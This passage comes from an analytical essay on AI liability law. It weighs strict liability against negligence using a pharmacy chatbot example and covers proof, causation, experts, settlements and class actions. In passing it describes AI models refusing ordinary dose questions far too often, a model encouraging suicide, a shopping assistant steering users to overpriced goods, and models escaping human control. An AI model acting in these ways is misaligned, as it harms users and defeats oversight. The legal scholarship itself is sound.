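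A company also can't be sure what the standard of care requires, since a jury may decide years later that basic tests were enough, or that full tests were not. Calfee and Craswell show that this uncertainty weakens a company's reason to take care, because a careless company may escape liability, but also strengthens it, because each extra precaution improves the company's chances in court. In the notation above, q becomes q(x), and spending more on care lowers both p(x) and q(x) in the expected payment q(x)·p(x)·D. The company gains from both reductions, but society gains only from the first, because when a company wins in court the victim still bears the loss. Companies may therefore take too little care or too much, depending on which effect is larger.

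If q is 40 percent whatever the company does, it chooses basic tests, at an expected cost of $1.1 million compared with $1.2 million for full tests. If full tests would cut its chance of losing to 10 percent, they become the cheaper choice at $1.05 million, without any increase in damages. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, gives a similar example of a factory that might leak toxic waste. The factory can take a precaution that reduces expected harm by $10,000. If the precaution also lowers its chance of being held liable from 25 to 10 percent, ordinary compensatory damages give it exactly the right incentive. With a fixed multiplier of four, the factory would save $40,000 by taking a precaution worth $10,000.

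A court could avoid this by recalculating the multiplier for each defendant. But in Craswell's example the careful factory would then pay $50 million after a leak and the careless one $24 million, which would strike most people as unjust. Few if any legal systems do this. American antitrust law triples damages for every defendant, and common-law courts usually award only compensation.

AI developers seem more likely to take too little care than too much. Extra precautions can lower q(x) only if a court considers them. If q is low because most victims never connect their injuries with the chatbot, running full tests hardly changes the company's chance of paying. Clearer standards would probably help in the cases that do reach court. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article on how companies respond to unclear law, finds that companies tend to comply more when the law is less uncertain.

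### Prices and sanctions

The two liability rules roughly match a distinction in Robert Cooter's 1984 article *Prices and Sanctions*. A price is a payment for doing something the law allows, such as the fee for a parking space, while a sanction is a penalty for doing something it forbids, such as the fine for parking in front of a fire station. Strict liability for a lawful activity works like a price. The company may release the chatbot, but each additional dollar of expected damages gives it slightly more reason to spend on safety. Damages for negligence work more like a sanction, because the company can avoid them entirely by taking reasonable care.

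To set a price, courts must know how much harm the company did, but they can let it choose its own precautions. Sanctions require courts to know how the company should have behaved, though the amount matters less. Craswell cites Cooter for the point that if the standard is clear and courts make no mistakes, any penalty above the minimum needed for compliance has the same effect. In the example, where q is one quarter and the negligence standard requires full tests, the company behaves the same way whether damages are $80 million or $800 million. If courts sometimes err, very large damages frighten careful companies too. In a later article, *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, Cooter recommends that courts typically impose the minimum punishment needed to deter the wrong.

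For frontier AI, both kinds of information are scarce. Weil argues that strict liability is easier for courts because they don't have to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field. Weil is right about care, and it is easier to value a hospital bill or a destroyed building than to judge a test procedure, but setting liability at the right level still requires an estimate of q.

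If damages are a penalty for breaking the law, a company that budgets for them has planned to break it, and a court has reason to raise the penalty until the plan is unprofitable.

### The decision to release a model

Even after full testing, the new chatbot's expected harm is $0.5 million. The company bears this cost under strict liability, while the victims bear it under negligence. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI to dynamite blasting, which may throw debris somewhere unexpected however careful the crew is. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) makes the same comparison to argue for strict liability.

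Who bears the remaining risk also affects whether the company releases the chatbot at all. If the company would earn $0.3 million from the release after paying for full tests, it would go ahead if it were liable only for negligence. Under strict liability with certain enforcement, it would lose $0.2 million on average, so it would not release the chatbot. Economists distinguish how carefully someone does a risky thing from how much of it they do, which they call the activity level. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra distance puts pedestrians at risk however well he drives, but few if any judges would let a jury call the detour negligent. If he were strictly liable, he would have to decide whether the view was worth the risk.

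In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil argues that frontier AI has the same problem. A plaintiff claiming negligence has to identify a precaution the defendant should have taken. If a model does harm through behaviour that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent, there is no such precaution, and in Weil's view a court could not find the developer negligent for deciding to release the model anyway.

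Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a ball hit out of a cricket ground, Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Courts do not fault the truck driver, partly because society accepts ordinary driving, including detours. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable acceptance of releasing a dangerous AI system because its behaviour is hard to predict. He also points out that juries get broad instructions about what a reasonably careful person would do, and that these don't mention activity levels.

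Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger where a release is plainly too dangerous, but Weil's point still holds in closer cases. The release in the example makes society $0.2 million worse off if only the company benefits, and a jury would need good estimates of the risk and the profits to see that. Once a court finds a release reasonable, the company pays nothing for the remaining risk, so it has no financial reason to release slightly fewer versions.

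The same gap affects safety research. Weil argues that only strict liability encourages developers to look for new precautions, because reasonable care requires only established ones. Suppose the company could spend $0.2 million to develop a test that cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, preventing $0.4 million of expected harm. If it already meets the negligence standard, it gains nothing from developing the test. Under strict liability with certain enforcement, it saves $0.4 million in expected damages, so it develops the test. But with q at one quarter and ordinary damages, it saves only $0.1 million, so strict liability fails here too unless a court raises the damages.

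### Benefits that developers do not capture

If the chatbot is worth $0.4 million more to the pharmacies' customers than they pay for it, perhaps because it answers questions at night, releasing it makes society $0.2 million better off. But a strictly liable company still expects to lose $0.2 million, so it keeps the chatbot off the market. Ramakrishnan's central economic argument against strict liability is that a developer that collects only part of a model's benefits but pays for all of its harms will hold back models worth having. He thinks the problem is especially serious for general-purpose models, which benefit many people who never pay the developer.

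The effect would show up in individual answers as well as in whole releases. If a developer must pay whenever someone hurts himself using a model's answer about the safe dose of a common medicine, it may train the model to refuse such questions far too often. Strict liability could also push developers out of consumer chatbots and into business services, where fewer users are in distress. A model that teaches programming well will also teach a few future hackers, and a developer strictly liable for misuse would have to pay for the harm from their crimes.

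The traditional view, stated by an English judge in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), is that the public is better off without a dangerous machine if its owner cannot pay for the damage it causes out of what he earns from it. Ramakrishnan doubts that markets work so neatly, and notes that liability has probably driven useful vaccines off the market. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* lists COVID vaccines, rocket launches and cell towers among the innovations that developed under limited liability. The list suggests that limiting liability may help innovation, but it leaves out technologies that prospered without such limits, so it cannot show how much the limits mattered.

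Shavell and Weil would use subsidies to address the uncaptured benefits. The company would pay for the harm it causes, and the government would pay the company for the benefits it gives away. In the example, a $0.4 million grant for releasing the chatbot would restore the right decision. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy doesn't change the company's incentives for individual answers, because a company that gets the grant either way still saves money by making the chatbot refuse questions about doses. To correct that, the government would have to subsidise particular capabilities in particular circumstances. He doubts that any legislature will set up such a scheme or that officials could run it well.

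This is a strong objection to strict liability for everything a model does, but its strength depends on how the company would respond. Weil argues that exempting developers from liability makes sense only if liability would remove more benefit than risk. If a developer can make a model much safer without making it much less useful, as it can by fully testing the chatbot, liability mostly pushes it to do so. Negligence liability can also make developers too cautious, because courts make mistakes and lawsuits are expensive. Ramakrishnan concedes this, but notes that judges can dismiss weak negligence claims early.

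Some supporters of strict liability would limit it to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. The lost benefits are probably smallest for these capabilities, since few ordinary users need them. Ramakrishnan objects that the boundary is hard to draw. If the ability to carry out a cyberattack unaided counts as abnormally dangerous, it is unclear whether the ability to find flaws in complicated software should count too, and people defending computer systems need to find those flaws as much as attackers do. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) argues for different liability rules for different uses of AI and kinds of harm, which fits the economics better than a single rule.

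### Who in the company responds

The model treats the developer as one person who adds up costs. In a real company, somebody has to estimate the expected damages and persuade the people who control the release date. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule helps the company's lawyers persuade them, because a general counsel can tell the executives that following the best industry practice will protect them in court. He worries that strict liability would leave more decisions to businesspeople and programmers. His argument concerns harms large enough to bankrupt the company. For damages the company can afford, a finance director could still show that full tests save $0.8 million under strict liability if enforcement is certain. The lawyer's argument is easier to make, though, because she can point to what competitors do, while the finance director has to rely on a disputed estimate of the risk.

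The people who decide on a developer's precautions often don't pay the damages. Polinsky and Shavell warn that punitive damages against a corporation often fall on its shareholders and customers without increasing the punishment of the employees responsible. A manager who pushed for an early release may have collected a bonus and left by the time of the judgment. Hyperdimensional adds that managers tend to avoid thinking about extreme risks because the possible costs are so large, and concludes that liability alone gives them only a weak incentive to guard against catastrophes.

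Frontier developers also use contracts with business customers to push liability onto smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute. If the pharmacy chain had agreed to reimburse the chatbot company for 60 percent of any damages, the chatbot company would choose basic tests even if every victim sued and won. The chain would have good reason to demand better testing, but it may not know enough about the chatbot to ask for the right tests.

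Delay between the injury and the payment has a similar effect. A fast-growing company that expects to earn 20 percent a year on its money will treat a $50 million judgment paid five years after the injury as costing about $20 million at the time of the injury. It would then choose basic tests, at an expected cost of $1.1 million instead of $1.2 million, even if it were certain to lose in court. Some courts award interest from the date of the wrong, but this would solve the problem only if the interest rate were as high as the company's expected return.

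Competition makes precautions more expensive for a developer. If full tests delay the release and a rival wins customers worth $1 million in profit, full tests now cost the company $2.5 million in total under strict liability with certain enforcement. Basic tests cost $2.3 million, so the company chooses them. The lost profit is mostly a transfer from one company to another, so from society's point of view it is not a good reason to test less. Damages would have to rise to about $57 million for the company to choose full tests again, but the formula D = h/q gives only $50 million. If the rival faced the same liability and ran the same tests, neither company would lose as much by waiting.

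A developer cannot be held liable for every way it makes another developer less careful. Weil describes a hypothetical case in which Meta releases a model openly, Chinese companies learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts people. Weil concedes that no court could plausibly hold Meta liable.

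## Proving breach and causation, and who holds the evidence

A few ordinary hurdles are enough to produce the enforcement probability of one quarter in the pharmacy example. Suppose a customer asks the chatbot about two drugs, follows its advice and falls ill. She has to discover that the answer made her ill, identify the company that built the model, show which precaution it should have taken, and show that this precaution would have prevented her illness. If she has a 70 percent chance of clearing each hurdle, she has about a 24 percent chance of clearing all four. If a pharmacist passed the answer on to her, the company may also blame the pharmacist. If she has the same chance of overcoming that defense, her overall chance falls to about 17 percent.

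The 70 percent figure is only illustrative, and multiplying it assumes that the hurdles are independent, when in practice they overlap. A chat log that proves what the chatbot told her may also show whose model it was, and courts tend to find causation more readily when the carelessness is obvious. Her chance of clearing all four hurdles would then be higher than 24 percent. If the law removed one hurdle, q would rise to 34 percent, just short of the 35 percent at which the company would pay for full tests under negligence. Removing two would raise q to 49 percent, enough for full tests even under strict liability.

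### Finding out that AI was involved, and whose it was

Some injured people never suspect that an AI model was involved. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, gives the example of a hospital patient who does not know that AI played a part in her treatment. The victim of a cyberattack has a similar problem, because she sees the damage but not the attacker's tools. The developer may have a log if the attacker used a model on its servers, but Ramakrishnan points out that it will be harder to show he used that model if he downloaded the weights and ran it on his own computer.

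A customer who knows that a chatbot misled her may still not know who built it, since many companies sell products under their own names that run on another company's model. Under the European Union's revised product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), she can ask the distributor if she cannot identify a responsible company in the EU. The distributor becomes liable itself unless it names such a company, or its own supplier, within a month. She has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the company. Under a correction published in May 2026, the directive applies only to products marketed after 8 December 2026. These rules do not help the hospital patient, who has no reason to ask anyone.

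### Showing what the developer should have done

To prove negligence, the customer must identify something a reasonable company would have done differently. Choi notes that people have tried for decades to define reasonable software development and still disagree sharply, with little evidence that any one approach is safer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for managing AI risk leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgment. Choi is somewhat more hopeful about AI than about software in general, because commercial AI developers form a small community and use similar methods.

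Other scholars worry that AI systems are too opaque for a court to judge. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, writing about highly automated vehicles, predicted expensive disputes over obscure engineering failures. Ramakrishnan thinks such fears are probably overblown. Courts already judge carmakers by their policies, their release decisions and the accident rates of their cars, and they judge careless people without understanding the neuroscience of carelessness. The customer can therefore show that the company skipped a test its own safety plan required, instead of having to explain which numbers inside the model produced the bad answer.

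The plaintiff must first obtain the plan, then find someone who can explain it to a jury. Ramakrishnan calls this the "proof-of-breach problem." He expects that someone injured by egregious behaviour could usually find enough evidence, but he worries about the cost. Suppose she has a 70 percent chance of winning $400,000, for an expected award of $280,000. If she must spend $200,000 on lawyers, documents and experts, she should accept any settlement above $80,000. Someone with the same costs and odds but a $200,000 injury would expect to lose money by suing.

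### Inferring negligence from a malfunction

Ramakrishnan would let a claimant reach the jury by proving that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way. The jury could then infer, but would not have to, that the developer was negligent, even without expert testimony or other evidence of a breach. The developer could still show that it had been careful. Ramakrishnan reasons that when a model encourages a user to kill himself, the developer probably either missed a serious risk that a reasonable precaution would have revealed, or knew about the risk and released the model anyway.

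He suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could combine: behaviour that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a person did it, and behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation of users or third parties. Advice to take two drugs that every pharmacist knows are dangerous together would probably meet the second definition, at least for a chatbot sold to answer questions about medicines, but a wrong answer about a rare interaction might not.

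This rule is based on an old doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from certain kinds of accidents, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window. One version requires that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Ramakrishnan finds that version of little use for AI, because control does not distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Another version depends on whether this type of accident ordinarily results from negligence, and he wants to make that test more specific. Many states already have a malfunction doctrine in products liability, but it applies only to products, so it would not cover a model that a company uses internally.

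The strength of an inference from a fault to carelessness depends on how many developers are careless. In the pharmacy example, a serious fault occurs 4 percent of the time after basic tests and 1 percent of the time after full tests. If half of all companies run only basic tests, those companies produce 80 percent of the serious faults, and a jury that infers carelessness from a fault will usually be right. If only a tenth of companies stop at basic tests, they produce 31 percent of the faults, so a fault is more likely to come from a company that ran the full tests. Ramakrishnan's rule avoids much of this difficulty by covering only egregious behaviour, but it gives less help with ordinary mistakes, which are often harder to prove.

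He also describes a more aggressive version that reverses the burden of proof, so that the developer loses unless it persuades the jury that it took reasonable care. A developer with no test records would struggle to do that.

The EU's directive is closer to this second version, except that the claimant must prove a defect rather than carelessness. A court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage, or if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must also presume that it caused her injury if such defects typically cause that kind of injury. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

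| Rule | What the claimant shows | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | A particular lapse | The jury can find that the developer was negligent |
| *Res ipsa loquitur* | An accident of a kind that ordinarily results from negligence | The jury may infer negligence |
| Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule | Clearly flawed behaviour by the model | The jury may infer negligence |
| His stronger version | Clearly flawed behaviour by the model | The developer must prove that it took reasonable care |
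| EU directive, obvious malfunction | Damage from an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use | The court presumes a defect unless the developer rebuts it |
| EU directive, complex cases | Excessive difficulty of proof, and a likely defect or causal link | The court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, unless the developer rebuts it |

European courts had already moved some way in this direction. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 case about pacemakers in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a group of devices could count as defective because it had a high failure rate, so patients did not have to show that their own device was faulty. A customer who could prove that one version of a chatbot gave dangerous answers unusually often might rely on the same reasoning.

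Under the directive, if a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must also order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can also make the company present the material in a form she can understand. If the company refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. American claimants already have broad rights to demand documents and question witnesses before trial, a process called discovery, so the directive matters more in countries where claimants lacked such rights.

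People who bring fault-based claims in Europe get less help. The abandoned AI Liability Directive would have given them common rules on disclosing evidence too, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. They can still sue for breach of contract, as LexisNexis' *EU product liability for AI and software* (2025) notes.

### Showing that the precaution would have helped

Even if the customer proves that the company carelessly skipped a test, the company can answer that the test would not have caught the fault. She has to show that the company would have delayed the release or added a safeguard if it had run the test, and that she would then not have fallen ill.

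American courts ordinarily require her to show that this is more likely than not. In the pharmacy example, full tests would have prevented three-quarters of the faults that remained after basic tests, so she would meet that standard if she knew the numbers. But suppose the missing test would have cut the risk only from 4 percent to 2.5 percent, preventing fewer than four in ten of the faults. Every claimant would then fail to prove causation, even if the test was so cheap that skipping it was plainly careless. The company would therefore have no financial reason to run it.

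Weil argues that the opacity of AI models will make this link especially hard to prove, which he counts as a reason for strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax rules that would otherwise defeat a whole class of deserving claims. If a company fails to warn of a danger, many courts let the jury presume that the victim would have followed a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a 1998 case about an overdose of a prescribed drug, Judge Guido Calabresi went further and held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain did not search for a sailor who had fallen overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court ordered full damages.

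These cases show that judges can be lenient about causation, but not how often they will be. The leniency also depended on strong evidence that the defendant was careless, so the cases offer little help to a claimant with weak evidence of a breach. Ramakrishnan suggests that judges might become less lenient about causation under strict liability, although he admits this is speculative.

Herbosch thinks the causation problem resembles one that courts already handle in medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure whether proper treatment would have cured the patient. He recommends targeted changes to tort law rather than a new system. One change is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, so claimants wouldn't have to prove fault. Ramakrishnan's definition of a manufacturing defect is narrower and seems closer to the usual one. It covers flaws in a single item, such as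 a badly assembled car, whereas bad training data affects every copy of a model.

### When a user or another company intervenes

A developer may argue that someone else's act was the real cause of the injury. Courts deal with this under "proximate cause," which excludes harms that are too remote or unforeseeable. Choi expects developers to use this defense when a user enters malicious prompts to make a model do what its developer tried to prevent. The defense is weak if such attacks are common, since courts have sometimes held that hijacking is foreseeable. The outcome is less certain when a doctor makes a mistake while relying on an AI diagnosis. The defense is strongest when someone else has retrained the model and it now behaves quite differently from the released version.

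When someone deliberately misuses a model, the claimant may also have to show that the model made a difference, because the attacker might have caused the same damage by writing the malicious code himself or getting it from another model. Evidence of this would come mainly from the attacker, who may be unknown or unwilling to talk.

Under the European Union's directive, a developer can reduce its liability for damage caused by a defect if the injured person was at fault, but not because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. The injured person can therefore sue the company that retrained the model, but she still has to prove that one version or the other was defective.

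### The shortage of independent experts

Plaintiffs in medical malpractice cases can usually look for a doctor at another hospital to testify. Someone suing a frontier developer has fewer options because so many of the experts work for the developers. Ramakrishnan notes that many of the leading independent evaluation organisations were founded by former employees of these companies, who may still own shares in their former employers. Evaluators also rely on developers to give them access to models voluntarily, and an expert who testifies against a developer might lose that access. Academics also have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

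Ramakrishnan infers these difficulties from experts' incentives, and he thinks some plaintiffs will overcome them. If he is right, a claimant could have all the relevant documents and still be unable to explain them to the jury. His malfunction rule would let her reach the jury without an expert on the breach, but the developer could still call its own engineers to testify that its testing was excellent. She would then need an expert to contradict them.

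### Reasons not to investigate

Developers run most of the tests on their own models and decide what to record. A company that tests thoroughly can show a jury that it was careful, but Ramakrishnan points out that the same records may also help prove causation and expose the company to punitive damages by showing that it knew about the danger. The same pattern occurs in lawsuits over toxic substances. Car and chemical manufacturers face regulators that can demand tests, reports or recalls, while no regulator oversees most AI testing in the United States.

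How risky it is for a company to keep records depends heavily on what it would do with a bad result. If it could fix the fault cheaply, the test would save it money by preventing lawsuits, but if the fix would delay a profitable model by a year, the company might prefer not to know. Ignorance does not protect it completely under negligence law, because a jury can find that failing to test was itself careless. The claimant would then have to prove what the missing test would have shown, without any results as evidence.

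Evidence of carelessness would matter less under strict liability. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would solve the problem, because such evidence could still increase awards for pain and suffering or lead to punitive damages. Strict liability would also make evidence of causation more dangerous to the company, because a claimant who proved causation would not have to prove anything about the company's conduct.

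His main example is the choice between offering a model on the developer's own servers and publishing its weights. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that someone will use the model on the servers for an attack that does $100 million of damage, and a 4 percent chance if the developer publishes the weights. Victims could trace the attack to a model on the servers 80 percent of the time, but to a downloaded copy only 20 percent. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $1.6 million if it keeps the model on its servers and $0.8 million if it publishes the weights, even though publishing doubles the expected harm. Under negligence, the developer would save money by choosing the servers if juries considered only publishing careless. If they considered both choices reasonable, negligence would give it no reason to prefer either.

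Choi describes the standard argument that strict liability forces a company that knows how to reduce harm to either do so or pay for the results. He adds that this works only if the company has such knowledge. When nobody knows how to prevent the harm cheaply, strict liability only penalises the company.

Ramakrishnan worries most about risks that nobody understands well, such as models that escape human control or help people make biological weapons. He thinks any liability to pay compensation will discourage investigation to some extent, and that even penalties for failing to investigate are unlikely to cancel this effect.

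### Information that lawsuits bring out

Jacob and Shapira argue nearly the opposite in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*. Lawsuits reveal how companies behave, and customers, employees and regulators can use that information to avoid or punish the careless ones. In a negligence case, lawyers ask what the company knew, when it knew, and what its competitors were doing. Under strict liability, they mostly ask whether the company's activity caused the harm, which gives outsiders much less information about whether to trust the company.

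In their opening example, some doctors' organisations lobbied in the 1990s to replace negligence with strict liability, although this would have made it easier for patients to win. Jacob and Shapira attribute this to concern for reputation, because insurance pays the damages but cannot restore a doctor's good name after a lawsuit has exposed poor work. They also describe how the *Chicago Tribune* used depositions and other documents from parents' lawsuits to show that certain cribs and car seats were dangerous. The documents were damaging even though the manufacturers had settled those cases and no court had found them negligent. The investigation won a Pulitzer Prize in 2008. Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, similarly values the tort system as a source of information about avoiding accidents, partly because the two sides in a case have opposing interests and the system is fairly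 distant from interest-group politics.

If Jacob and Shapira are right, a drawback of Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule is that claimants who can win by showing the chatbot's answers have less reason to search the company's emails. Ramakrishnan accepts this, but objects to making an injured person spend more on a good claim for the benefit of strangers. He also expects claimants to keep searching, because evidence of serious misconduct can bring larger awards. Early complaints against OpenAI support this expectation, since they go well beyond the chatbot's answers and allege that the company rushed its safety testing. Jacob and Shapira also recognise that the prospect of punitive damages leads claimants to look for evidence of serious misconduct even under strict liability.

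The two arguments concern different stages of a company's work. Discovery can bring out an existing test report, but not the results of a test that nobody ran. The reputational damage that Jacob and Shapira welcome also strengthens the incentive that Ramakrishnan fears, because a company that expects its reports to end up in a newspaper has more reason not to write them. Neither side has measured these effects for AI developers. Jacob and Shapira call the evidence for the reputational benefits only suggestive, and Ramakrishnan relies on reasoning about incentives and on experience with other products.

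Their argument probably works better for common injuries from chatbots. Developers keep chat logs and test their products' answers for commercial reasons, so lawyers will have plenty of evidence to find, and a pattern can emerge after a few cases. Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger for rare and severe risks. A company can sell a model for years without studying whether it might help someone make a weapon, and there may be no injured person to bring a lawsuit until it is too late for the information to do much good. A company that must test for other reasons, such as to comply with the EU's AI Act, is less able to remain ignorant of the risks.

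The EU's product liability rules partly address deliberate ignorance. A developer can escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, so a company gains nothing under this defense by failing to look. But the presumption against companies that withhold evidence covers only evidence they have, so it does not reach a company that never tested for the defect.

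### Confidential settlements and legal privilege

Much of what lawsuits uncover never reaches the public. Most cases settle, and Jacob and Shapira report that most settlements are confidential. Suppose the chatbot company offers the customer $600,000 for her $400,000 claim if she keeps quiet about the test it skipped. She gets more than she would in court, and the company also gains if her silence prevents even one similar $400,000 claim that had a better than even chance of succeeding. Other customers lose, because they still don't know that the chatbot may have made them ill, and anyone who does sue has to uncover the skipped test again. Jacob and Shapira therefore want judges to be more cautious about enforcing secrecy agreements and about protective orders, which restrict what the parties may do with documents from discovery. The EU's directive also lets courts restrict the use of trade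 secrets that a company has to disclose, so a claimant may see a safety report that the public never sees.

Legal privilege can keep documents from the claimant. In the United States, it protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to seek or give legal advice. A related rule protects most material that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. A developer therefore has a reason to have its lawyers commission a sensitive investigation, or to ask for the findings orally. The underlying facts are not privileged, however. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege covered what employees told the company's lawyers, but that the other side could still question the employees about what had happened.

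Courts also look at why a company wanted a report. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach at the bank. The bank's lawyers had requested the report, but the bank would have needed a similar one for business reasons. A developer's routine safety tests would be difficult to protect from disclosure for the same reason. An investigation that begins after an injury is easier to protect, and it may contain the best account of what went wrong. Engineers who learn about the cause only through their lawyers may find it harder to share the lesson with other developers.

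## Harms spread across many people and many causes

Even with every document she needs, a customer has no reason to sue over a loss of $20. Neither do the millions of other people who lost the same amount, so the company keeps the money. This is one form of diffuse harm, harm spread so thinly over victims or causes that no single claim captures it. An AI shopping assistant that steers each user towards slightly overpriced goods would cause this kind of harm. In other cases the injury is serious but has several causes. A hospital's diagnostic tool might misdiagnose a patient because of a flaw in the underlying model, a software firm's changes to it and a doctor's careless question. Some damage has no obvious claimant, as when machine-written fake news leads people to doubt accurate reports too.

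### Small losses to many people

If the shopping assistant costs ten million people $20 each, the total loss is $200 million. When suing costs more than $20, nobody sues and the developer pays nothing. If 1 percent of the victims use a cheap claims procedure, the developer pays $2 million. It would then lose money by spending $3 million to fix the assistant, although the fix would save its users $200 million. A court using the damages multiplier to correct this would have to award each claimant $2,000 for a $20 loss.

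A loss can be too small to justify the cost of challenging it, which Smuha calls the threshold problem in *Beyond the individual* (2021). She also describes a knowledge gap, since people often cannot see how an AI system has treated them. A borrower who pays a slightly higher interest rate than her neighbour rarely knows what the neighbour pays. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) cites an estimate that discrimination cost Black and Latinx borrowers $765 million a year in extra interest. The figure appears to come from a study that covered human loan officers as well as algorithms, so software probably caused only part of the loss.

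A class action lets one person sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. In American federal courts, a judge must first find that the questions the class members share outweigh the ones they don't, and that a class action is better than the alternatives. Members of a class seeking damages are included unless they opt out, so the case covers people who never knew they had overpaid. The developer now faces a $200 million claim. If the lawyers take a quarter of the award, each customer gets $15, but the developer's incentive depends on the total it pays. A settlement can remove much of that incentive. If it pays only customers who send in a form, and 5 percent do, the developer pays $10 million and keeps the rest.

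The class also needs a legal basis for its claim. Its members lost only money, so negligence probably won't provide one, and they would have to rely on their contracts or a consumer-protection statute.

In the European Union, Directive 2020/1828 allows consumer associations and public bodies approved by a member state to sue on behalf of consumers. Each country decides whether its residents join automatically or have to sign up, but consumers living elsewhere always have to sign up. If only 1 percent sign up, the developer again pays $2 million. An association can also ask for an injunction without proving that any consumer lost money or that the company was at fault. The directive covers breaches of the AI Act, but any right to compensation must come from other European or national law.

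Public authorities don't need a customer to come forward. State attorneys general, several of whom sued AI companies in 2026, can seek penalties under consumer-protection laws. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted one violation for each of the ten million customers and set the penalty at $20, the developer would pay for the whole loss. But officials choose their cases, and the overcharged customers cannot make them sue. An attorney general with a small staff may prefer cases about injured children.

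### Arbitration clauses and differences between claimants

Many companies' terms of use, including OpenAI's 2024 terms for American consumers, require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator one at a time. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple sued AT&T over $30.22 in sales tax on phones it had advertised as free. The US Supreme Court held that federal law overrode a California rule that made class-action bans unenforceable in consumer contracts of this kind. Two years later, in *American Express v. Italian Colors*, the Court enforced such a ban even though proving one merchant's claim would have cost more than the merchant could win.

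These clauses sometimes backfire. If the developer must pay $1,500 in fees for each arbitration and 10,000 customers file at once, it owes $15 million in fees for claims worth $200,000 in total. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate separately with more than 5,000 couriers, as its own contracts required. An arbitration clause does not usually bind people who never agreed to it, such as a bystander or an attorney general.

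Differences between claimants are harder to overcome. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected a class settlement for people exposed to asbestos, partly because they had encountered different products for different lengths of time and had different illnesses, or none yet. Users of a medicines chatbot would have the same problem, since their questions, answers and medical histories would all differ. The shopping assistant's customers have a better chance of suing as a class if they all overpaid because of the same ranking rule. But if the assistant writes a different sales pitch for each customer, the developer can argue that some would have bought the goods anyway.

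When claims differ too much for a class action, courts can still handle them together. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) reports that California's Judicial Council assigned a judge in December 2025 to consider coordinating several product liability suits over ChatGPT. The litigation against social media companies is much larger, with about 10,000 individual injury cases and nearly 800 suits by school districts, by Hilbert's count. Coordination helps people with serious injuries by letting them share the cost of documents and experts, but it does little for someone who lost $20, because each person still needs a claim worth bringing.

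### Several contributors to one injury

Hilbert divides the work behind an AI system's output into layers. Someone chooses what the system optimises for, someone trains it, someone deploys it with particular instructions and safeguards, a user types a prompt, and someone is supposed to watch for problems afterwards. He argues that courts can trace the decisions at each layer with existing law, but he lists how to divide liability among these people as a gap that still needs reform.

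American states differ in how they divide damages when several parties are at fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $100,000 injury for which the jury puts 1 percent of the fault on the victim, 1 percent on a rich defendant and 98 percent on a poor one. The rich defendant owes $1,000 under proportionate liability, but the victim can collect $99,000 from it under joint and several liability. Some states impose joint and several liability only on defendants with at least 51 percent of the fault. A few states still bar a victim from recovering anything if she was even slightly at fault.

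If a start-up with little money builds a careless product on a large developer's model, joint and several liability gives the developer a reason to check whom it supplies. It may also make the developer pay almost all the damages for the start-up's carelessness. Proportionate liability avoids that, but the victim then bears whatever the start-up cannot pay, and the developer has little reason to care how the start-up behaves. Colorado chose the proportionate approach in 2026 for discrimination suits over certain automated decisions, dividing liability between developers and deployers by relative fault.

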